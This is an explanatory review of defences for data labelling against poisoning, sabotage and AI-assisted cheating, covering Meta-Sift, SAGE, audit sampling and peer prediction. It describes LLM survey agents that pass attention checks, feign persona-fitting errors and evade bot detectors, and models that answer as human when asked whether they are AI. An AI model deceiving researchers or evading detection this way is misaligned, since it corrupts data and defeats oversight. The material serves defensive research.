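| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images missed | Poison left in the accepted set |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label | 8.3% | About 1.0% |
| The image and the label | 10.8% | About 1.3% |
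| Only the image | More than 86% | About 9.5% |

When the labels were correct and only the images had changed, the experts did little better than chance. Even in the other two cases, contamination in the accepted set could exceed the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues suggest testing whether people do better at higher resolution.

The results are more encouraging for golden sets, because an insider who flips answers changes only labels. If an independent expert checked all 200 items in the example and missed 8.3% of the false answers, they would find eleven of the twelve. They would also dispute about 17 correct answers, and someone would have to resolve those disputes. With one flipped answer left, the honest annotator would average 94.6% and the dishonest one 86.0%, so the test would work again.

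That estimate is probably optimistic. The false labels in the study were random, so a cat might have been labelled a truck. An insider who flipped only debatable answers would be harder to catch, and one who also chose the second expert could avoid the check.

### Picking a clean subset automatically

Zeng and colleagues' alternative is Meta-Sift, a program that picks a trusted set out of contaminated data. Many defences work with 1,000 trusted examples or fewer, so the program doesn't need to find every clean example.

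The method assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisoned ones. Meta-Sift therefore looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other:

$$\max_B\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L(\theta_B;z),\qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta;z)$$

Here $D$ is the whole dataset, $B$ is the part the program treats as clean, $\theta_B$ is the model trained on $B$, and $L$ is the loss on an example $z$. $B$ must contain at least half of the data.

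Trying every possible split would take far too long. Meta-Sift instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, which expresses how likely it is to belong in $B$:

1. Train a model briefly on all the data, with every weight set to 1.
2. Use a small second network to assign weights based on each example's loss, and adjust both networks so that the low-weight examples are the ones the model fits badly.
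3. Repeat the process to get five pairs of networks. Have each pair weigh randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred versions of the images.
4. Average the weights and take the highest-weighted images from each class.

On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose contained no poison under any of twelve attacks. On a dataset of road signs, I-BAU reduced attack success from 97.43% to 10.65% when it used Meta-Sift's selection as its trusted set. When it used a random sample of the contaminated data instead, attack success stayed at 96.55%.

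The method relies on poisoned examples being a minority in each class. It picked only clean images when 40% were poisoned. At 50% it failed, and roughly 12% to 32% of the images it picked in the affected classes were poisoned. Zeng and colleagues consider this attack impractical because an attacker would have to control hundreds of millions of examples in the largest datasets. But categories in labelling can be small. Rizoiu and colleagues' Reddit dataset had only 225 pro-Brexit labels, so adding 225 false ones would poison half the category.

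Meta-Sift also works only if the poison has a high loss under a model trained on the clean data. Flipped preferences between two nearly equal chatbot replies barely raise the loss, so Meta-Sift may miss them. It could also tend to leave out rare but correct examples if a clean model fits them badly. The requester's trusted set would then lack the unusual cases that an attacker might target.

Zeng and colleagues tested attackers who knew how Meta-Sift worked and added noise to the poisoned images to make them look clean. Meta-Sift still chose 1,000 clean images each time, including against the BadNets attack, which kept a success rate of about 90% with the noise. The test was less demanding for the Narcissus attack, because the noise also cut its success rate from 100% to less than 10%.

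### Starting from a few verified examples

In October, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) argued in *SAGE* that the requester should use poisoned examples as well as clean ones, since an expert who inspects data carefully enough to certify clean examples will also find some poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, SAGE uses 22 verified images: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

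A model trained on 22 images would simply memorise them. Han and colleagues instead train a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together. They then use it to compare every training image with the verified ones. The program estimates the probability that an image $x$ is poisoned as

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=e^{\tau s(x,x_j)}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 if verified image $x_j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The similarity between the two images is $s(x,x_j)$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. An image equally similar to all 22 gets a probability of 2/22, or 9%. SAGE removes an image when the probability reaches 50%.

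Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label attacks designed to make a model misclassify one particular image. On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in every setting and removed no more than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. The verified clean images needed to cover every class evenly. When they picked these images at random, SAGE removed roughly seven to twelve times as many clean images by mistake.

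They also tried Meta-Sift as a filter by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned images on average. Meta-Sift is designed to find a small clean set, which doesn't require ranking every poisoned image near the bottom.

SAGE did less well elsewhere. It found only 126 of 250 poisons on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, although that was enough to cut attack success from 30% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rate of the Narcissus backdoor attack from 91% to 13%, but another backdoor attack still worked 46% of the time.

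Finding the 22 images may also require inspecting many more than 22. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, an expert who never missed one would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. The inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' study missed 86% of poisons when only the image had changed, and an expert with that miss rate would have to inspect more than 1,400. The expert could inspect fewer if an investigation had already found some poisoned examples.

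Attackers could also make their poisons less alike, so that two confirmed examples would reveal less about the others. Han and colleagues leave it to future work to test such attacks and to test what happens when an expert certifies a poison as clean. The formula suggests that even a few such mistakes might matter. Suppose all the poisons are equally similar to one another and very different from every clean image. If an expert certified one poison as clean, the estimate for the remaining poisons would fall to 2/3, and SAGE would still remove them. With three such mistakes, the estimate would fall to 2/5, and SAGE would keep them all.

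## When AI answers the checks, 2020 to 2026

Gold questions measure how well someone can do the work. For years, a good score was also fair evidence that a person had done it, because software couldn't answer the questions. Now an annotator can paste every item into a chatbot and pass without reading any of them. The annotator also doesn't need to compare items with others to find the gold questions, because the chatbot answers gold and ordinary items equally well.

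How much this matters depends on what the requester is buying. If software reads house numbers correctly, the labels are fine, though the requester has probably overpaid for them. But a requester who asks which of two replies a person would prefer wants a person's judgment, and a chatbot's guess doesn't provide that.

Most of the evidence comes from online surveys, which often recruit people on the same platforms as labelling jobs.

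### Attention checks before chatbots

Opinion questions have no right answer, so survey researchers can't use gold questions to find careless respondents. They use attention checks, which include instructions on how to answer. A short check might be an instruction to click "Agree". A longer one hides the instruction in a block of text before an ordinary-looking question, such as one about the respondent's mood.

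Pei, Mayer and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Please*, built a program called AC-EasyPass to answer these checks automatically. They collected 91 different checks from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 24 from research papers and online forums. These 115 questions were too few to train a model, so they trained the program on WikiQA, a general collection of 2,118 questions with candidate answers, and kept the real checks for testing.

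The program turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measures how similar the question is to each answer option. One measure compares short phrases. Another gives more weight to the words in the question that are closest to the option, which helps when the instruction is only a small part of a hundred-word text. The program combines these measures and picks the highest-ranked option. It can therefore choose "asparagus" in answer to "Which of the following is a vegetable?" even though that word isn't in the question.

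The program AC-EasyPass answered 87 of the 115 checks correctly, or 75.65%. Choosing at random got about 20% right, and always choosing the first option got 14%. Eight of the program's 28 failures involved numbers, such as matching "thirtyfour" to "34". Pei and colleagues tried to defeat it by adding typos and distracting sentences to the checks, but judged both defences fragile.

A survey with several checks would still have stopped the program most of the time. If each check were equally hard, the program would have passed five in a row only about 25% of the time.

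### One prompt and an invented person

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) got much further with OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose language model. Westwood built an AI agent, a program that carries out a task on its own, to read survey pages, send the questions to the model and enter its answers.

For each survey, the software generated a persona with an age, race, education, income, home state and political party. The model received this persona, a record of its earlier answers and a prompt of about 500 words. The prompt contained instructions to answer as that person would, but no guidance on particular questions. The software also paused as if reading, moved the mouse and typed with occasional mistakes and corrections.

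Westwood gave an AI agent 20 attention checks, 300 times each. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. At that rate, it would pass all 20 checks about 97% of the time.

Some researchers try to catch software with tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks. It also made mistakes that fitted its persona, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when playing someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% when playing someone who hadn't finished high school. An annotation agent could presumably do the same, so a requester couldn't rely on suspiciously perfect gold scores to detect it.

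The agent could also push results in a chosen direction. Without special instructions, it named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it never to answer negatively about China cut this to 11.7%. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 AI respondents could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. The polls averaged 1,599 people, and the race was close.

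### What the platforms say

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than surviving on a survey platform. They say Westwood's paper blurs three different situations:

- A person asks a chatbot for help with some answers.
- A person gives an agent a link and lets it complete the survey.
- An agent joins a platform and keeps completing surveys with no human involved.

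Rothschild and colleagues think Westwood demonstrated only the second. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep account histories, check devices and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. An agent would have to build a believable record and avoid behaving too much like other agents. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from testing the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

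Shortly after Westwood's paper appeared, CloudResearch's *The AI Bot Threat to Survey Research* reported no confirmed cases of such agents among the 300 million surveys the company had reviewed in the previous year. CloudResearch requires its own panelists to show government identification and take a matching selfie, and it monitors their mouse movements and typing. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes a limit on how many surveys each person can take, which makes automation less profitable.

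CloudResearch has since found some agents. In *The Bots Have Arrived*, Robinson puts them at less than 0.1% of the company's traffic and says most were easy to catch, although a handful were "genuinely impressive".

These defences should make it expensive to run thousands of fake accounts. They do less against a real person who passes the identity check, builds up an honest history and then hands the work to an agent. The platform would have to detect the switch from the account's behaviour alone. Workers have a financial incentive to switch, since CloudResearch estimates that an agent can complete a $1.50 survey for about five cents.

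Ordinary commercial agents are easier to deal with. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three of them to complete a survey about drones (*A Penny for Your Prompts*). Gemini refused in all 90 attempts. Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys between them, but disclosed that they were AI in 61. They completed fewer surveys when the prompt told them to avoid detection. In Westwood's set-up, by contrast, o4-mini gave the human answer every time it was asked to type one answer if human and another if a language model, and so did seven of nine other models. A detector that catches commercial agents may therefore miss one built to deceive it.

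### How common are AI answers?

Two preprints give very different estimates of how often AI agents answer online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which Prolific funded, recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk as coming from agents, but no more than 1% on any other platform. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* tested participants from seven platforms and found that between 6% and 41% failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed.

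Part of the gap may come from what each test detects. Prolific's main test checks the survey-taker's software environment for an agent operating the browser, so a person who copies answers from a chatbot could pass. The other preprint counts everyone who fails its tests, which could include people using chatbots and careless people. If the tests caught every agent and everyone else failed at the in-person rate, the share of agents would range from about 4% to 40%. But people at home may be less careful than people taking part in person, which would lower the range. The choice of platforms could also explain some of the difference.

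According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, in a trial, Prolific's detector correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* says the company's tests included a custom agent designed to go undetected. But the trial was too small to show what flag rates around 1% mean. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of people would still clear all 124 about 8% of the time, so the few cases flagged outside Mechanical Turk could all be false alarms.

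The responses flagged in the main study were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, like those of the simple scripted bots that have troubled surveys for decades. When the researchers gave the same survey to three AI chatbots, the chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure. Prolific's Andrew Gordon, who led the study, concludes that capable agents are still rare. But the same pattern would appear if the detector caught the crude bots and missed the capable ones. Its perfect score in the trial makes that less likely, at least for the kinds of agent it was tested on.

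Money and secrecy make the dispute harder to settle. Prolific sells access to human participants and employs two of the study's authors. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate and told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't given them its detector. Westwood's code is also private. Both sides have a security reason for secrecy, since publishing an agent helps fraudsters and publishing a detector helps them avoid it. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) gives the view of Prolific's chief executive, who calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now.

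Researchers can also think they have detected agents when there may be none. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots had already entered one of its Prolific datasets. The researchers later accepted that those patterns were not enough to show this.

Suspected chatbot use was higher on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific when Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on both platforms in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected anyone who admitted using AI, both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, or pasted at least once for every written question. These criteria flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All of them had approval rates above 98%, roughly the standard that Rizoiu and colleagues required for their Brexit labels. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants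 also had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that some were working together.

An independent contest could provide better evidence about detectors. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* (2026) offers $50,000 to anyone whose agent evades the company's detection. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) would mix 500 people with 500 AI runs and publish both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. CloudResearch says it already catches every commercial agent without false alarms, partly because the agents' cursors move in perfectly straight lines. The company expected the first results within weeks, but a July presentation, also titled *The Bot Olympics* (Paris, 2026), still listed the first round as under way. No results appear to have been published by early December.

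An unclaimed prize wouldn't prove that nobody can win it. The owner of an undetected agent could instead earn $50,000 from about 34,500 surveys, at a profit of $1.45 each, without showing the agent to the people who build detectors.

### From surveys to labelling

Westwood's 99.8% pass rate on attention checks doesn't predict how well software would do on gold questions, because a gold question may require expert knowledge, while anyone who reads an attention check can answer it. Software passes a gold test only if it labels accurately, but a model that labels 90% of items correctly would pass as often as a person with the same accuracy.

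The prevalence figures don't apply directly to labelling either. A survey may take five minutes, while a labelling contractor may work on one project for weeks, which gives the requester more behaviour to study. But many labels are single clicks, which leave the requester no writing to check for signs of a chatbot.

Written work is closer to the survey evidence. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in engineering fields such as language processing. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had seen AI-generated answers. Their projects included training models and evaluating model outputs. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to complete the survey.

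Of the 44 researchers, 28 treated unusually fast work as a warning sign, but it may not be a reliable one. In Xu and Malkin's study, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

Simple known-answer questions can still catch people who use AI carelessly. Only 67.4% of Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users answered a reading-comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three chatbots answered the same question correctly, so someone who used AI for everything would have passed. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used AI for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

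Agreement checks have a different problem, because people who use the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose each two-answer item gets five votes, and the annotators and the model are each right 90% of the time. If the annotators make mistakes independently, the majority is wrong on 0.9% of items. That rises to about 4.4% if 40% of annotators copy the same model's answers. These annotators vote as a bloc without coordinating or intending any harm.

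### Contractors dismissed for using AI

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a report on contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Some of their projects involve more than 10,000 people. Cox spoke to three contractors, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three admitted to using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

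Other contractors review the work and look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. An internal document barred these reviewers from using AI in their own reviews, and from using AI-detection software because it was unreliable. It also said "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI," explaining that people could hide their AI use more easily if they knew what gave it away.

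That makes sense as security, and it resembles the reCAPTCHA team's advice about suspicious votes. But it also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a contractor with a naturally repetitive style can't explain it without knowing that it caused the suspicion. The signs also apply mainly to written work, so they help little when the contractor only chooses between two replies.

The report shows that at least one large labelling operation depends heavily on human suspicion to enforce its ban on AI use. It doesn't show how common that use is, because it relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, and reviewers can count only the cases they notice.

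A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, described sometimes choosing the worst response on purpose and at other times choosing at random without paying attention. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That may be true of occasional bad choices spread over many topics, but it would be less true if a saboteur concentrated them on one topic, as in the preference-poisoning experiments by Wu and colleagues. Such a saboteur could use AI to label everything else accurately and quickly.

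### Scoring what the AI labels leave out

A requester can't tell from one click whether a person or a chatbot chose the answer, but patterns across many answers may help. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to this problem by giving annotators credit for agreeing with one another in ways that AI labels don't explain.

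The requester first has an AI model label the items, then groups together the items that received the same AI label. Within each group, the program checks how often two annotators match on the same item. It subtracts how often they match when it compares one annotator's answer to one item with the other's answer to a randomly chosen item. For questions with two possible answers, the expected score for annotators $i$ and $j$ is

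$$S_{ij}=\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\bigl[P(\text{match on same item}\mid k)-P(\text{match on random items}\mid k)\bigr]$$

where $Z$ is the AI label and $k$ stands for each value it can take.

Suppose the requester's model labels ten comments "harmless". Annotator A reads them and marks comments 1 and 2 as toxic. Annotator B reads them and marks 1, 2 and 3. Annotators C and D copy the model's labels.

| Pair | Match on the same comment | Match on random comments | Score |
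|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% | 62% | 0.28 |
| A and C | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| C and D | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The 62% comes from how often A and B use each label (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7). A and B score well because they noticed the same toxic comments that the model missed. C and D score zero because their agreement adds nothing to what the requester's own model already provided, although an ordinary agreement check would rate them as the best pair.

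The method works less well if the copiers use a different model. If C's model also marks comment 1 as toxic, C matches A on 90% of the same comments and 74% of random ones, for a score of 0.16. That is more than half of B's score with A, and C hasn't read any comments. The requester therefore needs a good guess about which models annotators use.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had compared pairs of chatbot replies to 10,461 prompts. The researchers treated the original annotators as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4's labels, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% usually gave the most common answer.

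The table shows how often each method ranked a random honest annotator above a random cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Raw agreement | Dawid and Skene's method | Peer prediction without AI labels | Peer prediction with AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
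| Preferred replies | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The AI labels made little difference for the comments but helped a lot with the preferred replies. They also made the results more dependable. In the worst tenth of runs on preferred replies, peer prediction without AI labels scored 0.43 or less, which means it tended to rank cheaters above honest annotators. With them, the worst tenth scored 0.77 or less. Labelling half the questions with AI was usually enough to beat the version without AI labels.

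Even at 0.85, the method would rank the cheater higher in about one comparison in seven. That might justify a closer look at someone's work, but it would be weak grounds for dismissing them. The real accuracy could be somewhat better or worse, because some of the "honest" annotators may have been cheating already and the added cheaters were simulated.

Zhang and colleagues proved that annotators who answer honestly earn a higher expected score than those who mix honest answers with random ones or ones copied from AI. The main condition is that, after accounting for the requester's own AI labels, honest annotators agree with each other more than copiers agree with them or with other copiers. The condition generally held in their tests when the requester and the copiers used the same model.

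Protection against every possible strategy requires much more. The requester's AI labels would have to explain almost all the agreement among copiers, and also any link between the copied labels and the truth. In the tests they didn't, even when everyone used the same model. Annotators could exploit this by reading each comment, also asking a chatbot, and answering "toxic" if either they or the chatbot judged it toxic. Zhang and colleagues showed that combining answers this way can sometimes earn more than honesty. They consider such strategies unrealistic for people who want to save effort, but a saboteur might accept the extra work. A saboteur would also lose very little of the score by lying about one item in a hundred and labelling the rest honestly.

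The method depends on people noticing things the AI misses. If the requester's model had also marked comments 1 and 2 as toxic, A and B would score zero, like the copiers. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models, which are far behind those available in late 2026. A newer model may reproduce more of what people agree on, which would lower honest annotators' scores.

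## Manipulating audits and the reviewers who carry them out

Because reviewers judge the finished labels themselves, an audit can catch bad labels that passed every earlier check. It has four steps:

1. Annotators or a supplier submit a batch of labels.
2. The requester draws a sample from the batch.
3. Reviewers mark each sampled label right or wrong.
4. The requester accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough errors, and otherwise sends it back.

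An attacker can interfere with every step of an audit. A supplier can change labels after submitting them, and anyone who can predict or influence which labels are sampled can keep bad ones out of the sample. An attacker can also recruit a reviewer, or keep the number of errors too low to trigger a rejection.

A saboteur with no inside access can still get bad labels past an audit by keeping them rare. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, adapted a method that the US military once used to check deliveries of equipment. Under one of their plans, reviewers check 428 labels from a batch of 1,000, and the requester rejects the batch if more than eight of those checked are wrong. If a saboteur falsifies three of the 1,000 labels (0.3%, the share that Wu and colleagues flipped in their preference attack) and the rest are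 correct, the batch passes even if reviewers find all three. If the batch also contains ten accidental errors, it still passes about 95% of the time, compared with 99.7% without the sabotage.

The plan assumes that errors are independent, so it treats eight misclicks the same as eight wrong labels that all favour one company.

### How many labels to check

Suppose a share $r$ of the labels is bad, reviewers recognise a share $c$ of the bad labels they see, and the requester draws $n$ labels at random from a large dataset. The chance of catching at least one bad label is

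$$1-(1-rc)^n$$

With 0.3% bad labels, it comes to:

| Labels checked | Reviewers recognise every error | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 45% | 26% |
| 300 | 59% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 78% |

Real audits tend to be small. In their survey of research datasets, Klie and colleagues found that the median sample size was 200 and that nobody gave a statistical reason for the size they chose. People often picked a round number or a percentage.

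Reviewers matter as much as sample size, since halving $c$ has the same effect as halving the number of bad labels. The creators of TACRED inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%, but other researchers later inspected every item and found 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to use larger samples, but it is too wide to be due to chance. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, and the creators found about 20. Either the creators missed most of the errors or the later inspectors applied a stricter standard.

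Sensitivity also depends on the attack. The experts in Zeng and colleagues' study missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. At a sensitivity of 14%, reviewers who checked 1,000 examples would have only a 34% chance of catching an attack that poisoned 0.3% of the dataset.

To detect a campaign, a reviewer has to notice that several errors concern the same topic or come from the same annotator. One bad label isn't enough, because honest annotators make mistakes too. If they get 5% of labels wrong, 1,000 checks will find about 50 honest errors and three malicious ones. The honest count varies by about seven from sample to sample, so three extra errors don't stand out in the total. With perfect reviewers, the chance of finding at least two malicious errors to compare is 80% with 1,000 checks but only 23% with 300.

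Checking each category separately can help a lot. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels, 1,000 concern one company, and a saboteur has falsified 300 of those. That is 0.3% of the dataset but 30% of the category. Twenty checks within the category would catch at least one false label 99.9% of the time, which is better than 1,000 checks spread over the whole dataset. But the requester has to think of the category first. A saboteur can choose one that cuts across the requester's divisions, or one that the sampling plan rarely covers. For example, an audit that concentrates on items where annotators disagreed will rarely reach a topic on which a bloc of annotators voted together.

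### Predicting or influencing the draw

If reviewers always check the first 50 labels in a batch, an annotator who learns this can label those honestly and falsify others. A supplier can also exploit a fixed number of audits by counting them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a classic model by Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a set number of visits over a longer series of periods and the inspected party can count them. If a requester plans to audit five of a supplier's 20 batches, the supplier knows after the fifth audit that the remaining batches won't be audited. Giving every batch an independent one-in-four chance of an audit requires the same number of audits on average, and the supplier can never be sure that a batch will go unaudited.

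A supplier that chooses its own audit sample doesn't need to predict which items will be checked. The evidence comes from fairness audits, in which a company gives an auditor part of its data to show that its model treats two groups alike. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) showed that a deliberately biased sample can be hard to detect. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a company could bias its sample undetected if a regulator with access to all the data ran seven statistical tests on it.

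Lafargue and colleagues used a common measure of fairness, the rate of favourable decisions for the worse-off group divided by the rate for the other group. Many rules require at least 0.8. On an income dataset, the true figure was 0.67, but a sample of 10% of the data could show 0.95 without failing any of the tests. With a 20% sample, the highest undetected figure fell to 0.84. On an employment dataset, where the true figure was 0.30, no undetected sample got above 0.37. The tests therefore stopped large lies better than small ones, and a supplier hiding 0.3% bad labels needs only a small lie. The researchers recommend larger samples and advise auditors not to let the audited party choose them freely.

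A supplier can also draw several random samples and show the auditor only the best one. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculated the effect for a sample of 100 from 1,000 items, ten of them bad. A single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but a supplier that secretly makes five draws can show a sample with no bad items 88% of the time.

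Even a fair draw fails if the supplier can edit the labels afterward, because it can correct the 100 that the reviewers will see and leave the other 900 unchanged.

### Fixing the labels before drawing the sample

The remedy, called commit-then-sample, is to lock every label before drawing the sample. A requester that receives the whole batch can save a copy that the supplier can't edit and then draw its own random sample. Cryptography is useful when the supplier won't hand over the batch until the requester accepts it, or when the requester must prove to someone else that the draw was fair.

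Karamuk and colleagues published a protocol for those cases in November, mainly with private AI tests in mind. Applied to labelling, it would work like this:

1. The supplier computes a hash of each labelled item. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the item changes. The supplier mixes a secret random number into each one, because otherwise anyone with the item could work out its label by hashing every possible answer.
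2. The supplier signs the list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers, which record the time.
3. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon picks the sample. The beacon is a network of computers that jointly publish an unpredictable number every three seconds, so neither side controls the draw.
4. The supplier reveals the chosen items. Anyone can recompute the draw and check the items against their hashes, and an item that the supplier fails to reveal should count as an error.

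To prevent repeated draws, the two sides agree on a name for the audit in advance, and the servers refuse a second list under that name. The requester also asks the servers directly what the supplier registered. Otherwise the supplier could respond to an unlucky draw by blaming a technical fault and starting again under another name. These protections work as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

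The basic idea is older. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) describes an earlier scheme by Du and colleagues for catching people who fake results on shared computing networks, and *VeriLLM* (2025) uses commit-then-sample to check whether rented computers really ran a language model. The method also takes little computing time. Karamuk and colleagues committed to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds on a laptop, though they tested the protocol only on local servers.

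The protocol proves that the sample was drawn fairly from the list the supplier registered, but a supplier could leave its worst items off that list, and a reviewer could still fail to recognise a bad label. A requester worried about its own insiders should also compare the hashes again just before training, because someone could swap labels after the audit.

### Whether audits deter cheating

An audit can also prevent bad labels by making people afraid of getting caught. Economists study this with inspection games, which *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) defines as contests between an inspector and an inspectee. Suppose an annotator gains $g$ by cheating on a label that nobody audits and loses $F$ when caught. If the requester audits a share $q$ of the labels and reviewers recognise every bad one, cheating doesn't pay when

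$$(1-q)\,g-qF\le 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q\ge\frac{g}{g+F}$$

If guessing a label saves ten cents' worth of effort and getting caught costs $5 in withheld pay, auditing 2% of labels is enough to remove the incentive to guess. At that rate, someone who guesses 100 labels also has an 87% chance of having at least one of them audited.

As with peer-prediction payments, a saboteur's outside rewards change the calculation. If a competitor would pay $500 for a false label and getting caught still costs $5, the requester would have to audit 99% of labels. If the saboteur uses a throwaway account with nothing to lose, $F$ is zero and the requester would have to audit every label. Saboteurs also need fewer bad labels than people who are saving effort. If 2% of labels are audited, someone who falsifies five has a 90% chance that reviewers see none of them. Even if reviewers see one, the requester can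 hardly dismiss the annotator for a single mistake, because honest annotators make mistakes too.

Deterrence also weakens when reviewers can't recognise cheating. If they recognise a share $c$ of bad labels, the penalty has to be at least

$$F\ge g\,\frac{1-qc}{qc}$$

If 5% of labels are audited, the penalty needed to deter cheating is 19 times the gain when reviewers are perfect and 199 times when they recognise one bad label in ten. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) finds the same problem in networks that pay people to run computing jobs. As low-effort substitutes become harder to tell from honest work, the deposit needed to deter cheating grows without limit, so the network has to rely more on reputation. In labeling, a chatbot's answer to a preference question is one such substitute.

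Paying annotators for agreeing with one another may not let requesters audit less. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared spot checks alone with spot checks combined with several kinds of peer prediction. Under fairly natural conditions, the combined schemes needed at least as much checking as spot checks alone to make honesty the most profitable arrangement for everyone.

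Reviewers respond to incentives as well. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled one AI that solves problems and another that decides whether to audit the answers. In the model's equilibrium, audits are just frequent enough that cheating brings no net gain. A heavier penalty for cheating therefore reduces auditing but leaves cheating unchanged, because the amount of cheating depends on the auditor's own rewards. If the auditor gains 10 points for each catch and loses 1 point per audit, with nothing extra lost for a false alarm, it will audit only when more than 10% of the answers are bad, so the equilibrium share of bad answers is 10%.

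Agarwal and colleagues used the model to train AI systems, and they note that the equilibrium is generally unstable, so it is a poor forecast of what a labelling team would do. But it is still a reason not to let reviewers decide how much to check. A requester can avoid the problem by fixing the audit rate and announcing it, as long as nobody can predict which items will be audited. *Recursive Inspection Games* shows that an inspector does better by committing to a strategy openly, and *Audit Games* (2013) argues that an audit should still work when the adversary knows the method.

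### Paying a bonus for passing

A requester can also reward good results instead of punishing bad ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models a company that can't see how hard an annotator works. The company estimates the annotator's effort from $n$ answers, either to golden questions or to ordinary items that it checks afterwards, and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. The annotator knows the rules and chooses how hard to work.

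If effort were fixed, adding questions would quickly remove the doubt over whether a good annotator gets the bonus. The remaining uncertainty would shrink exponentially. But a more precise test also lets annotators relax until they are only just above the pass mark, where chance still matters. Once they do that, the best achievable rate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

Suppose 100 questions leave an uncertainty of 5%. With 400 questions, this slower rate would cut it to about 2.2%, and the exponential rate to 0.0006%. These figures are only illustrative, because the rates describe the trend for large numbers of questions. The requester should still expect annotators to aim for the pass mark, and should set that mark at the quality it needs.

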